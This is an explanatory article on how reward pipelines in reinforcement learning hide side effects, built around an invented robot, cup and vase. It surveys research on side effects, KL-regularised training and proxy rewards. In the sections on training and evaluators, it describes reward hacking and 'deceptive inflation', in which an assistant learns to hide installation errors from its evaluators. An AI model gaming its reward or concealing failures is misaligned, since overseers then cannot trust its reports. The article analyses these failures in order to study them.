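# How the Perception Pipeline behind a Reward Decides What an Agent Ignores

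## What a reward sees before it scores

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number that scores how well things went, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. It has only the score to learn from, because nobody tells it which action would have been right. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with supervised learning, where a teacher supplies labelled examples to imitate. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train robots, and also language models that write code, fill in forms and make payments.

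The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, now usually a neural network. A run is one complete attempt at a task, and the reward is the score. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A γ just below 1 slightly favors a quick success over a slow one, which will matter in a later example involving a vase.

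In textbook notation, the reward is a function of the true state of the world and the action taken, but outside a simulator the true state isn't available, so the reward is computed from something like a camera image, a log, a final answer, or a few rows of a database. The reward pipeline is every step between what happened and the number that training uses. A step that discards information is a filter. If two runs differ in a way that matters to people but earn the same reward, the pipeline has a blind spot.

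One step of the pipeline is often itself a trained network. The older practice was to write a formula for each task, such as the distance from the cup to its target plus a bonus for arrival. A reward model replaces the formula with a network that scores runs. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such methods for robots. It defines a reward model as an evaluator that takes a task description, plus whatever evidence its interface accepts, and returns a probability of success, a percentage of progress, or a preference between two runs. Many of these models are vision-language models, networks that take images or video together with text. "Grader" is the wider word for anything that turns evidence of a run into a verdict or a score, including ordinary test code.

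### A cup, a shelf and a vase

In an invented example, a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. A camera across the room records the attempt, and software crops the last frame to the shelf and passes it to a vision-language model along with the instruction. The model returns a number between 0 and 1. A vase stands on a side table half a metre to the left, outside the crop.

In one run, the arm places the cup on the shelf and the vase stays where it was. In another, the arm's elbow knocks the vase to the floor and smashes it, but the cup is placed just as neatly. After cropping, the last frames of the two runs are identical, so both runs score 0.97.

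The pipeline didn't malfunction, and the crop may well have a good purpose, since designers crop and mask images to keep clutter and lighting from affecting the score. The instruction also never mentioned a vase. So we can fairly ask in what sense, if any, the second run went wrong.

A side effect is a change that the agent causes and the task did not ask for. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) studies the unwanted ones. In one real case it describes, a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. The paper classifies side effects by several properties, including whether they can be reversed and whether they stop the agent from finishing its task. Breaking the vase is irreversible, whereas a mark on a wall can be painted over. Breaking it also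 does not stop the robot from finishing its task, and designers have trouble spotting such side effects in advance.

Software engineers call the unwritten part of an instruction the frame condition. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, divides a correct run into a postcondition, which is the requested change, and a frame condition, which requires everything else to stay as it was. If the instruction is to put a cup on the shelf, the postcondition is that the cup is there, and the frame condition covers the vase, the other cups, the shelf and the paint on the wall.

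The idea goes back to the frame problem, a puzzle in logic that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed in 1969. They wanted to describe the effects of actions in mathematical logic without listing everything that actions leave unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, anyone would conclude that it is now blue and in the garden. The two rules yield only that it is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

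One can patch this with extra statements, called frame axioms, about what each action leaves unchanged: moving does not affect colour, and painting does not affect position. But M actions and N properties need almost M × N of these axioms, so twenty actions and five hundred properties need nearly ten thousand. Logicians preferred a default rule, the "common sense law of inertia", under which an action leaves a property alone unless there is evidence to the contrary. Making this rule precise took a lot of work because classical logic does not allow rules with open-ended exceptions, though according to the encyclopedia the technical problem is now more or less solved. Programmers ran into a similar problem. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, in *"And nothing else"*, describe formal specifications that grow long and cumbersome because they lack a way to express that a procedure changes nothing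 else.

The logicians' remedy doesn't help with rewards. The law of inertia is an assumption that is useful for predicting what an action will do. Using a pipeline that reads only the shelf amounts to making the same assumption about the vase, which may have broken during the run. Something has to check whether it survived. That check can't require that nothing else changed, because the arm ends in a new pose and the battery is lower. If a spoon was resting in the cup, as in the encyclopedia's example of a tea-making robot, the spoon has moved too. Somebody therefore has to decide which changes are a normal part of the task.

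### Where the vase drops out

In this example, the vase never enters the pipeline. Cropping can cause this, but so can a camera angle from which the arm hides the side table, or a mask that blacks out everything except the cup and the shelf. A pipeline that samples one frame every five seconds can miss a collision that lasts half a second. Similarly, a language agent's transcript may be cut to fit the grader's input limit, removing the record of a deleted file. No later stage can recover the missing evidence. If two runs leave identical evidence, a grader can't tell them apart, and as Liang and colleagues put it, the evidence interface bounds what is identifiable.

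Suppose the engineer notices and widens the crop. The shards now appear in the lower left corner of the image, but the score may still not change. In a typical reward model, a component called the encoder compresses the image into a list of numbers, which the model then compares with another list that represents the instruction. Comparing whole images can average away a small local change, such as a few shards of porcelain. The training data matters too, because a success judge can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negative examples cover, as Liang and colleagues observe. If every failure in the training data shows a cup that missed the shelf, the network will treat porcelain on the floor as a failure only if it learned to do so from its earlier general training.

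Designers sometimes want this insensitivity, and *Masked IRL* (2025) shows how it differs from deletion. The method learns a reward from demonstrations and language, using a mask for each instruction that marks which elements of the robot's state are irrelevant. The reward network still reads the whole state, because setting the masked elements to zero would completely discard useful information if the mask were wrong. During training, the method adds random noise to one masked element at a time and penalizes the network according to how much the reward changes. If the vase's position is masked, the agent ends up in nearly the same situation as if the position had been deleted. Some sensitivity can survive because the training objective weighs this penalty against fit to the demonstrations.

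The engineer could use a better judge, one that describes the picture as showing a cup on the shelf and a vase in pieces on the floor. The judge then scores the picture against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria: cup on the shelf (0.6), cup upright (0.3) and gripper empty (0.1). All three are met, so the score is 1.0. Information about the broken vase reached this last step of the pipeline, but it didn't affect the score because no criterion covered it.

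These losses should be kept separate because they need very different repairs. A wider lens can bring a vase into the crop but can't add a missing line about breakage to the rubric, and adding that line doesn't help while the vase is out of view. The losses can also mask one another, and this engineer had to fix two of them before the rubric's omission made any difference.

### The policy has its own view

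The input to the reward, described above, is separate from the input to the policy, though people easily confuse the two. The policy may receive data from a wide-angle camera and a depth sensor that the reward pipeline never uses. A robot that breaks a vase may well have detected it, and may even have had its position to the millimetre, when the reward pipeline had no record of the vase.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this split for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare runs and a reward model learns from their choices. In its set-up, the policy has access to the full state, while the people judge from observations that may leave things out. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch "evaluation-side partial observability". At each step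 the agent observes the state s and chooses an action, and the whole run is written τ. The evaluator receives only O(τ), which is whatever the observation channel lets through. The reward is a function of O(τ) alone, and the vase is in s but missing from O(τ).

Better sensors for the policy therefore don't solve the problem. They let the robot locate the vase more precisely but give it no reason to protect it. Saisubramanian and colleagues make the same point with an agent that scratches a wall. The agent may observe the scratch without knowing that anyone minds, and so not try to avoid making another.

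In the reverse mismatch, the agent can observe a side effect only through a penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that when this feedback is external, it may be enough for the agent to observe the conditions that trigger the damage. A robot that cannot see the vase could learn to keep its elbow in when it reaches left, provided the reward drops whenever the vase breaks.

### What training does about it

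A blind spot does not settle how the agent will behave. That depends on what else is going on around the vase.

Leave the vase where the arm can pass on either side of it at no cost in time. Both routes then earn the same total, and the result is indifference: training pushes neither towards the breakage nor away from it. Abrich constructed a counterpart in software by editing a benchmark's own correct solution to a task so that it sent one payment request twice. The benchmark's tests passed the edited run just as they passed the correct one. Training on those verdicts would not correct a policy that sends the duplicate, and would not push a policy into sending one. This is less comforting than it sounds. Learning by trial and error involves trying many motions, and if a clumsy one also delivers the cup, nothing weeds it out. A policy that started out careful may stay careful, but the reward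 does nothing to keep it so. (The indifference is also only direct. If a shard lands on the shelf and spoils the picture, the reward depends on the vase after all, by luck.)

If the vase instead stands in the straight line between the arm and the shelf, going around it might take 14 steps and going through it 10. With a reward of 1 when the cup arrives and γ = 0.99, the careful route has a return of 0.99¹⁴, or about 0.869, and the route through the vase has a return of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. Training now favours breaking the vase, although the reward function hasn't changed and still doesn't mention vases. This is a trade-off, in which the agent sacrifices something the reward ignores to get more of what it rewards. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the everyday example of a self-driving car that drives through puddles at speed, which is optimal for travel time but unpleasant for pedestrians.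 Sometimes no careful route exists, as when every road to the destination has puddles, and someone has to decide how much splashing is acceptable.

Exploitation differs because the agent's behaviour shapes the evidence. Holding a cup in mid-air between the camera and the shelf is easier than letting go of it without tipping it, and in a flat cropped image the held cup can look like a cup on a shelf. If that pose scores 0.97, training will settle on it. Lang and colleagues describe an early experiment in which human evaluators misread the movements of a simulated robot hand, and they give their own example from software. An assistant installs a program for a user and can suppress error messages. A user who sees no error cannot tell whether the assistant left the system untouched or botched the installation and hid the message. If the user reads silence as a good sign, the assistant learns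 from the feedback to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy appears to earn more than it does. The assistant need not intend to deceive, because training reinforces hiding the error whenever doing so scores better.

The mid-air cup is a clear case of reward hacking, which means raising the reward while doing worse at what the reward was meant to measure. The vase in the straight line is also a case of it if "put the cup on the shelf" was always meant to include leaving the vase alone, as most people would say it was.

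## What theory predicts for features the reward cannot see

Training can change how often a robot breaks vases even if its score is the same whether or not a vase breaks. A short calculation shows that breakage can more than double under such a reward, or fall by more than half with a slightly different robot.

### Same evidence, same return

Let φ be everything the pipeline does to a run before scoring, such as filming, cropping and sampling frames. Scoring uses only the result, z = φ(run), so the reward is r = f(z), where f may be a one-line formula or a large vision-language model.

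A policy's expected return is the average reward over the runs it might produce. Sort those runs into groups that share the same z. Every run in a group earns the same f(z), so the average becomes

expected return = Σ P(z) · f(z),

where the sum covers every possible z and P(z) is the probability that the policy produces evidence z. Nothing else about the policy appears in the sum. Two policies with the same distribution over z therefore earn the same return, whatever they do to the vase. (If quick successes count for more, the time of arrival is simply part of z.)

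Suppose a careful robot and a clumsy one produce the same mix of cropped images, but the clumsy one breaks forty vases in a hundred runs. Every choice of f gives them the same average reward. A better judge or a finer scale of scores only changes f, so the engineer has to change φ to reward the robots differently. This result holds for any algorithm, network or environment, but it can't be used to predict which of the two robots training will produce.

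### How a KL penalty carries old habits along

To predict that, one has to know where training started. Engineers seldom train a large policy from nothing. They start from one that already does something sensible, and many add a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. Write old(run) and new(run) for the probabilities of a run under the starting policy and the trained one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(new‖old), is the average of log(new(run)/old(run)) over the new policy's runs. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Training then maximizes

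average reward − β · KL(new‖old),

where a large β ties the policy closely to its old behaviour. The best possible policy is

new(run) = old(run) · exp(r/β) / Z,

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Researchers call this an exponential tilt of the old policy.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a version of the following short proof. If we call the right-hand side best(run), taking logarithms gives log(new/old) = log(new/best) + r/β − log Z. When we average this over the new policy's runs, multiply by β, and subtract the result from the average reward, the reward terms cancel and the objective becomes β log Z − β · KL(new‖best). The first term does not depend on the new policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when new and best are identical. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula from the Boltzmann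 distribution of statistical physics through control theory in the 2000s, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

Now suppose two runs leave the same z. They earn the same r, so the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same number, and their ratio stays what it was:

new(run given z) = old(run given z).

Training shifts probability between groups of runs with different rewards, but it doesn't change the relative probabilities within a group. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, point out that the probability ratio between any two equally rewarded runs stays the same, even if their evidence differs. They also defend using the formula when engineers set no explicit penalty for moving away from the old policy, because training starts from that policy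 and rarely runs to convergence, so the new policy usually stays close to it.

A weaker penalty doesn't change the proportions. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that as β falls towards zero, the tilt becomes reward maximization over the runs that the starting policy could already produce. Even then, the top-scoring runs keep the relative probabilities they had under the starting policy.

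### The vase in numbers

Suppose the robot initially gets the cup onto the shelf in 20% of its runs. It breaks the vase in half of those successes, because its most reliable reach passes low over the side table. It also breaks the vase in 10% of its failures, most of which end with the arm stalled far from anything fragile. Overall, the vase breaks in 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18% of runs. The reward is 1 for a cup on the shelf and 0 otherwise.

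Training raises the success rate to 90%. This takes a β of about 0.28 in the formula, which multiplies the odds of success by 36. The vase still breaks in half of the successes and a tenth of the failures, so breakage is now 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 46%. Training made the robot do more of what it already did when it succeeded, which often included hitting the vase.

Training with the same reward and crop can make a robot safer if the correlation is reversed. A different robot breaks the vase in 5% of its successes and 20% of its failures, because it fails when it swings wildly. Before training, it succeeds in 20% of attempts and breaks the vase in 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 17% of them. The same training raises its success rate to 90%, which lowers the breakage rate to 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 6.5%.

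So the direction depends on the starting policy, which one can sample before training begins. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the general rule in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study language models that agree with a user's false beliefs, but their theorem covers any behaviour. A behaviour's frequency changes by its covariance with exp(r/β) under the starting policy, divided by Z. For the first robot, exp(r/β) is 36 for a success and 1 for a failure, so Z is 8. The covariance is 2.24, so the frequency rises by 0.28, from 18% to 46%.

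Under gentle training, the rule reduces to a comparison of averages. An outcome becomes more frequent when its mean reward exceeds the mean over all the starting policy's runs. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states the rule in this form and uses the tilt to predict which mistakes robot training will amplify. The first robot's vase-breaking runs succeed 56% of the time, against 20% for all its runs. The second robot's vase-breaking runs succeed 6% of the time.

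The change also scales with p(1 − p), where p is how often the starting policy shows the behaviour, so in this idealized setting training can't amplify vase-breaking in a robot that never breaks the vase to begin with. The direction of the change can also flip as training gets stronger. Shapira and colleagues show that a few rare runs with very high rewards can come to dominate, even when the behaviour earns less on average.

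β also determines how much a small reward advantage changes behavior. With a binary reward, the first robot's breakage rate can approach 50% but never exceed it. If the reward also favors speed, the route through the vase earns 0.904 and the route around it earns 0.869, as before. That gap raises the share of successes that break the vase from 50% to only 53% at a β of 0.28, but to 97% at a β of 0.01.

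The same effect can occur without training the policy. An engineer could instead simulate ten attempts each time and execute the one with the highest score. For the first robot, this gives a success rate of 89% and, again, a breakage rate of 46%. Shapira and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem for this method, called "best-of-N" selection.

### Where the formula is only approximate

The tilt reweights whole runs, which a policy can't always do. A language model that writes a single reply chooses every word, so it can in principle reach any distribution over replies, and the formula is exact. The formula is also exact for a robot in a deterministic environment. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) states a related equivalence that also requires deterministic dynamics, for a penalty that favours randomness instead of closeness to an old policy.

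When the environment is random, a run depends on luck as well as the agent's choices. Suppose one motion earns 0.5 every time, while another earns 1 in a tenth of its runs and 0 in the rest, and the old policy uses both equally. With a β of 0.1, the whole-run formula makes the second motion about fifteen times as probable as the first, although it earns a fifth as much on average. The formula does this by raising the chance that the second motion earns 1, which no policy can do. Sergey Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) traces the error to an implicit assumption that the agent controls the dynamics as well as its own actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the resulting risk-seeking as an artefact of the mathematics.

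The remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed and adjust the probability of one action at a time, according to the future reward each action leads to, minus future penalties. If two actions have equal prospects, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. In a world with some randomness, the robot therefore keeps its old mix of motions. The vase calculation becomes an approximation in such a world, but the first result, that equal distributions over z earn equal returns, remains exact.

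Real training also departs from the formula because an update that makes one run more likely changes the network's behaviour in situations that no sampled run covered. Luo and colleagues call the tilt a first-order description because fine-tuning also creates new behaviour.

Training methods can also narrow a policy to behaviours it already favours. Nicolicioiu and colleagues show this in a toy problem with 100 actions, where two separate quarters of the actions earn equal reward. GRPO, a common algorithm that compares runs within a group, kept using both rewarded regions whenever it had a KL penalty. Self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct solution, collapsed onto the region it had slightly favoured at the start, at every penalty strength. This is partly because of the objective. The copy scores solutions higher when they resemble the one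 it saw, and common solutions are the most likely to be used as the example. A robot trained this way that slightly preferred the route over the side table could end up using only that route.

### When discarding information does no harm

In reinforcement learning, state abstraction means treating several states of the world as one, deliberately discarding information to give the learner a smaller problem. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought the scattered versions together in one framework, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews five types. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent acting step by step.) The types differ in what two states must have in common to be merged.

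The strictest kind is bisimulation. It merges two states only if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads to each merged group with the same probability. An agent that plans with the merged states loses no reward. Looser kinds may require only that merged states share the same best action.

The immediate reward depends on neither the colour of the wall nor the charge in the robot's battery. Bisimulation lets the designer drop the colour but not the charge, because a nearly flat battery will stop the arm on some later reach and reduce its reward.

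Bisimulation treats the vase the same way as the wall. If the shards don't get in the arm's way, the agent can earn exactly the same rewards, now and later, whether the vase is broken or intact, so bisimulation merges the two states. The merge is correct under the theory, which takes the reward as given and keeps only the distinctions that matter for earning it. The vase is irrelevant by that standard because the reward omits it, so its irrelevance is no evidence that omitting it was safe.

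The filter does no harm if people would equally value any two runs that leave the same z, because some function f of z then reproduces their values exactly. In that case the filter can hide the battery, since the reward only has to score the run and the policy can still read the charge. If people would value two such runs differently, no f is right for both.

Designers can measure less when a visible feature indicates the state of the hidden one. If the only workable reach passed well clear of the side table, a cup on the shelf would be good evidence that the vase was intact. But that evidence is only as good as the range of runs behind it, and the agent keeps trying new behavior during training.

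### When everything shares one budget

An agent loses no reward by sparing a vase that is out of its way. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world where sparing anything means giving up some reward, and where the agent keeps optimizing without end.

In their model, the world has L attributes that people value, s₁ to s_L, and human utility U rises with each of them. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which combinations of attributes are possible. C also rises with each attribute, so increasing one leaves less room to increase the others. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer gives the robot a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and the robot maximizes that proxy.

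Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The designers reward only the first two because those are the easiest to measure. If the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 and cannot fall below zero, utility starts at 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes stand at 5. The reward then keeps rising until the first two attributes reach about 7.1 and the others reach zero, but utility falls to 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

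The first theorem shows that if the optimization converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. The proof is an exchange argument. If one of these attributes were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed room to raise a rewarded attribute, and score higher, so the optimization would not have converged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this result is unsurprising and not necessarily bad.

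Their second theorem gives the condition under which optimizing an incomplete proxy must end badly. Suppose that for every utility level u, however low, the set of possible states with utility at least u is compact, which here means roughly that a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u. Then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any chosen u, as long as some unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy can be optimized without this result. Diminishing returns are the typical way to satisfy the condition, since each extra unit of revenue adds less value or requires giving up more of everything else. The floors also matter, and the recommender's loss stayed small because the floor was zero.

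This result is much worse for neglected features than indifference would be. In the tilt calculation, a neglected feature could improve or worsen depending on the old policy. Here the starting policy doesn't affect the final outcome, and all neglected attributes eventually get worse. The difference comes from assuming that C rises with every attribute, which means no attribute can be protected without raising C. That assumption fits the vase directly between the arm and the shelf, which takes four extra steps to avoid, but not the vase that the arm can pass on either side.

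Most real cases probably fall between the two, where care lowers the reward slightly. If a careful run earns d less than a careless one, the tilt multiplies the careful run's relative odds by exp(−d/β). The odds stay the same only if d is exactly zero. Otherwise, the change depends on the size of d relative to β, so the mild model describes the early stages of optimization and the harsh model describes where strong optimization leads.

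Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One requires the robot to hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. A proxy built around those values then equals true utility, so any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true utility. This is the reasoning behind penalties for side effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to protect a large and unknown set of attributes.

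The other remedy is to keep revising the proxy. If the robot might destroy any amount of value for a tiny gain in score, the safest plan is to switch it off at once. The analysis therefore assumes that the robot wastes nothing and lowers an unmentioned attribute only to raise a rewarded one. The designer then rewards whichever attributes currently yield the most utility per unit of resource. In the recommender example, these are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, the same point at which the fixed proxy begins to do damage. If the robot moves slowly enough between revisions, utility rises the whole way. Combining the two remedies, by trading only the most valuable attribute against the least valuable and freezing the rest, leads to the best possible state.

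In the theoretical model, the human who revises the proxy observes the full state of the world, so they can fix a rubric that lacks a line about the vase. But a person who works from the same cropped pictures as the reward model will have no reason to revise the rubric.

### Rewards that are nearly right

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, investigate how accurate a proxy must be to rule out catastrophe. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimizing it harder and harder drives true value to its minimum, regardless of the optimization method.

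In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which gives four possible states. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. A proxy that agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1 matches people's values in 75% of the states, yet an agent that maximizes it will cause the crash. In finite worlds where no state is perfect, ruling out such proxies requires agreement on every state. In continuous worlds, no accuracy short of perfection is enough, because a proxy can always have a very thin spike at the worst state.

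These theorems show that such proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the spike in their proof is not particularly natural. A blind spot is a more ordinary kind of error because it requires only a reward that is equally wrong wherever the hidden feature varies.

Under their definition, a proxy is catastrophic only if true value is bad at every point that maximizes the proxy. When the vase is out of the way, careful and careless successes tie for the maximum, so the proxy isn't catastrophic, and some optimization methods would pick the careful run. When the vase stands in the agent's direct path, only the careless run maximizes the proxy. Every method that optimizes hard enough then breaks the vase, and the final true value is whatever people assign to a delivered cup and a smashed vase.

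The same paper strengthens Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result in one respect. In a 2026 review that the paper reports, Neth objected that their model considers only proxies that leave attributes out, when a proxy might include every attribute and still be too simple. Cross and colleagues prove that such a proxy can also go wrong if it trades the attributes off at the wrong rate. In their example, a restaurant agent's proxy includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but the agent still sacrifices satisfaction completely.

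If the engineer adds the vase to the reward, its weight also has to be right. Suppose the robot earns a bonus for an intact vase, paid when the cup arrives. A bonus of 0.02 raises the careful route's return from 0.869 to 0.886, which is still below the direct route's 0.904. A bonus of 0.05 raises it to 0.912, so the robot goes around the vase.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, approach the problem by counting information. They study fixed rewards that score outcomes, and ask how many bits about human preferences such a reward must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximize it. Their lower bound is

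bits ≥ (1/p) · D.

Here p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one chosen outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures the gap between acceptable performance and the performance expected from maximizing an arbitrary reward. The 1/p appears because any particular good outcome may be unreachable, so the reward has to identify many good outcomes as fallbacks.

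The strength of the bound depends on the numbers chosen. With acceptable performance at 0.5, the arbitrary reward at 0.01 and p at one in a million, it comes to about 2.3 million bits, less than many phone photographs. The paper's prohibitive figures assume that specifying a single safe outcome takes terabytes and that there are millions or billions of fallbacks. The bound also assumes that outcomes have statistically independent values, so learning how bad one broken vase is doesn't help predict how bad the next will be. A second theorem lets whole groups of outcomes share a value, but still allows no learning from one group to another. Engineers train reward models precisely because these models can generalize from some outcomes to others, so the bound is weak evidence about learned rewards.

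The paper's other main result is more encouraging. For any positive number of bits, however small, some reward with no more information than that lets the agent do better than its uninformed starting point, given a suitable strength of KL penalty. The theorem requires that the starting policies that look equally good sometimes differ in true value. The recommender behaved similarly, gaining utility before it lost any. The theorem gives no way to find the right strength, and someone who can't see the neglected attribute will have trouble noticing when to stop. Marklund and colleagues suggest learning preferences continuously while the agent acts.

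### Evaluators who fill in what they cannot see

When people supply the scores, f includes their guesses about the parts of the run they didn't see. Lang and colleagues model these guesses as a belief B(run given o), which assigns a probability to each run that could have produced the observations o. The evaluator values the observations at the average true return under that belief. When comparing two recordings, the evaluator usually chooses the one they value more, and does so more reliably when the difference in value is larger. A standard reward model trained on enough of these choices learns this believed value, so the reward again has the form r = f(z), with the observations as z.

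The evaluator can now overestimate or underestimate a policy. Formally, a policy shows deceptive inflation, the error-hiding failure from the last section, when it looks better to the evaluator than the truly best policy does and the evaluator overestimates it by more. In the opposite failure, overjustification, the policy gives up real value to stop the evaluator underestimating it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next week's. They prove that when each state produces a fixed observation, and the feedback and the true return favour different policies, the policy that the feedback favours must show at least one of these failures.

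In the error-hiding example, the assistant has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5, or 6 if the assistant hides it. As before, a log with no entry for CUDA could mean that the assistant hid a failure or never tried. The table shows each policy's true value and the value the evaluator believes it has, for two combinations of the chance of success and how strongly the evaluator suspects a hidden failure.

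| After installing the driver | True value (success 50%) | Apparent value (suspicion 50%) | True value (success 10%) | Apparent value (suspicion 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first setting, the assistant should try the task openly, but training selects hiding errors because that looks better to the evaluator. A visible failure earns −4 in total. The evaluator values a silent log at −2, because it considers it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or simply stopped. Training would favor openness only if the evaluator, on seeing a silent log, put the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6.

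In the second setting the evaluator is that suspicious. CUDA will almost certainly fail, so the assistant should stop. But stopping leaves a silent log, which the evaluator now treats as a strong sign of concealment. Training therefore selects the open attempt, even though it loses 2.5 points on average and its only advantage is proving that the assistant isn't hiding anything.

An evaluator who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly would make neither mistake. Lang and colleagues point out that such a person could give correct feedback without observing anything, by calculating the policy's average return. They consider this unrealistic and turn to the more modest idea of having the learning algorithm account for the evaluator's limited view. An algorithm that knows B can treat the evaluator's choices as judgements about believed value and try to infer the true returns from them.

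Whether this succeeds depends on which differences in value cancel out when averaged under the evaluator's beliefs. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log with or without error suppression. If the value of success with suppression rises and the value of success without it falls, but their average under the evaluator's belief stays the same, the evaluator makes the same choices. No amount of feedback can therefore reveal which set of values is true. One candidate set may assign suppression a very high value, and a policy trained on it will hide errors even if the model of the evaluator is perfect. In general, feedback determines the returns only up to a constant plus any change that comes from a possible reward function and averages to zero under every belief. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity.

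The experiments tested the method on a simulated evaluator with known beliefs. Ordinary training chose a wrong policy in all four settings, while training that modelled the evaluator's view chose the right one in three. It failed in the first setting, where the assistant kept hiding errors. In the second, the assistant correctly stopped hiding them, but the feedback still left the returns ambiguous, and the paper attributes this success to luck. The other two successes came from an example about installing Python packages, where the feedback does determine the returns.

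When there is no ambiguity, small errors in B also produce only small errors in the returns. Obtaining B at all is harder, because it differs from person to person and nobody holds a belief about the complete state of a computer or a room. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them, which requires someone to list those features first.

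## Why robot designers crop, mask and erase what is rewarded

Anyone who computes a reward from images has to decide which parts of the image count. Robot designers often remove the rest by cropping the image to the work area, blacking out everything except the target, or painting the robot out of the footage. They have good reasons for this, and their published results mostly support them.

A common complaint about raw images is that they change when nothing relevant has changed. In *GORDON*, Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026) compared two learned rewards on a simulated task of putting shoes in a box. One, from an earlier method called XIRL, used raw pixels, and their own used a list of detected objects. Both rewards are negative distances to the goal, so successful runs should have totals closer to zero than failed runs, and the ratio of successful to failed totals should be below 1.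 With raw pixels the ratio was 0.90. Recolouring the scene and the objects raised it to 1.76, meaning that failed runs scored higher than successful ones. Recolouring could not change the ratio for the object-based reward, which stayed at 0.63, because that reward does not use colour.

Another reason is that designers want robots to learn from videos of people. *Human-to-Robot Imitation in the Wild* (Bahl, Gupta and Pathak, 2022) presents a method called WHIRL, in which a robot watches someone open a drawer, tries to do the same, and gets a higher reward the more closely its own video matches the person's. But a robot arm looks very different from a human arm, and models that compare videos are strongly affected by who or what is acting. With unedited videos, the robot succeeded in 47% of drawer trials and 53% of door trials, barely better than its first attempts. When software erased both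 the human and the robot from the videos, success rose to 83% and 92%.

Filtering can also remove the need to measure where objects are. The simplest reward for reaching an object is the negative distance to it, which a simulator provides directly. In a laboratory, measuring that distance requires depth cameras and extra processing, which can fail when objects are shiny or transparent or when the light changes.

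*QT-Opt* (2018) describes an older grasping system that used a crude filter to compute its reward. The robot tried to grasp something from a bin, moved its arm out of view, and took a photograph. It then dropped whatever it was holding back into the bin and took another. If the two photographs differed by more than a threshold, the grasp counted as a success. This test was good enough to train a policy that succeeded 96% of the time, and 3 of the 28 failures the researchers examined were successes that the test had missed. But subtracting one photograph from the other cancels whatever they share, so if the gripper crushed a neighbouring object during the grasp, the damage would appear in both and would not affect the reward.

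### Paying for the size of the target

Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, propose a reward simple enough to check line by line. A camera sits near the robot's gripper. At every step, software finds the target object in the image and produces a mask, a black-and-white picture in which only a box around the target is switched on. The target looks larger as the gripper gets closer, so the size of the mask can stand in for distance:

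share = target pixels / all pixels

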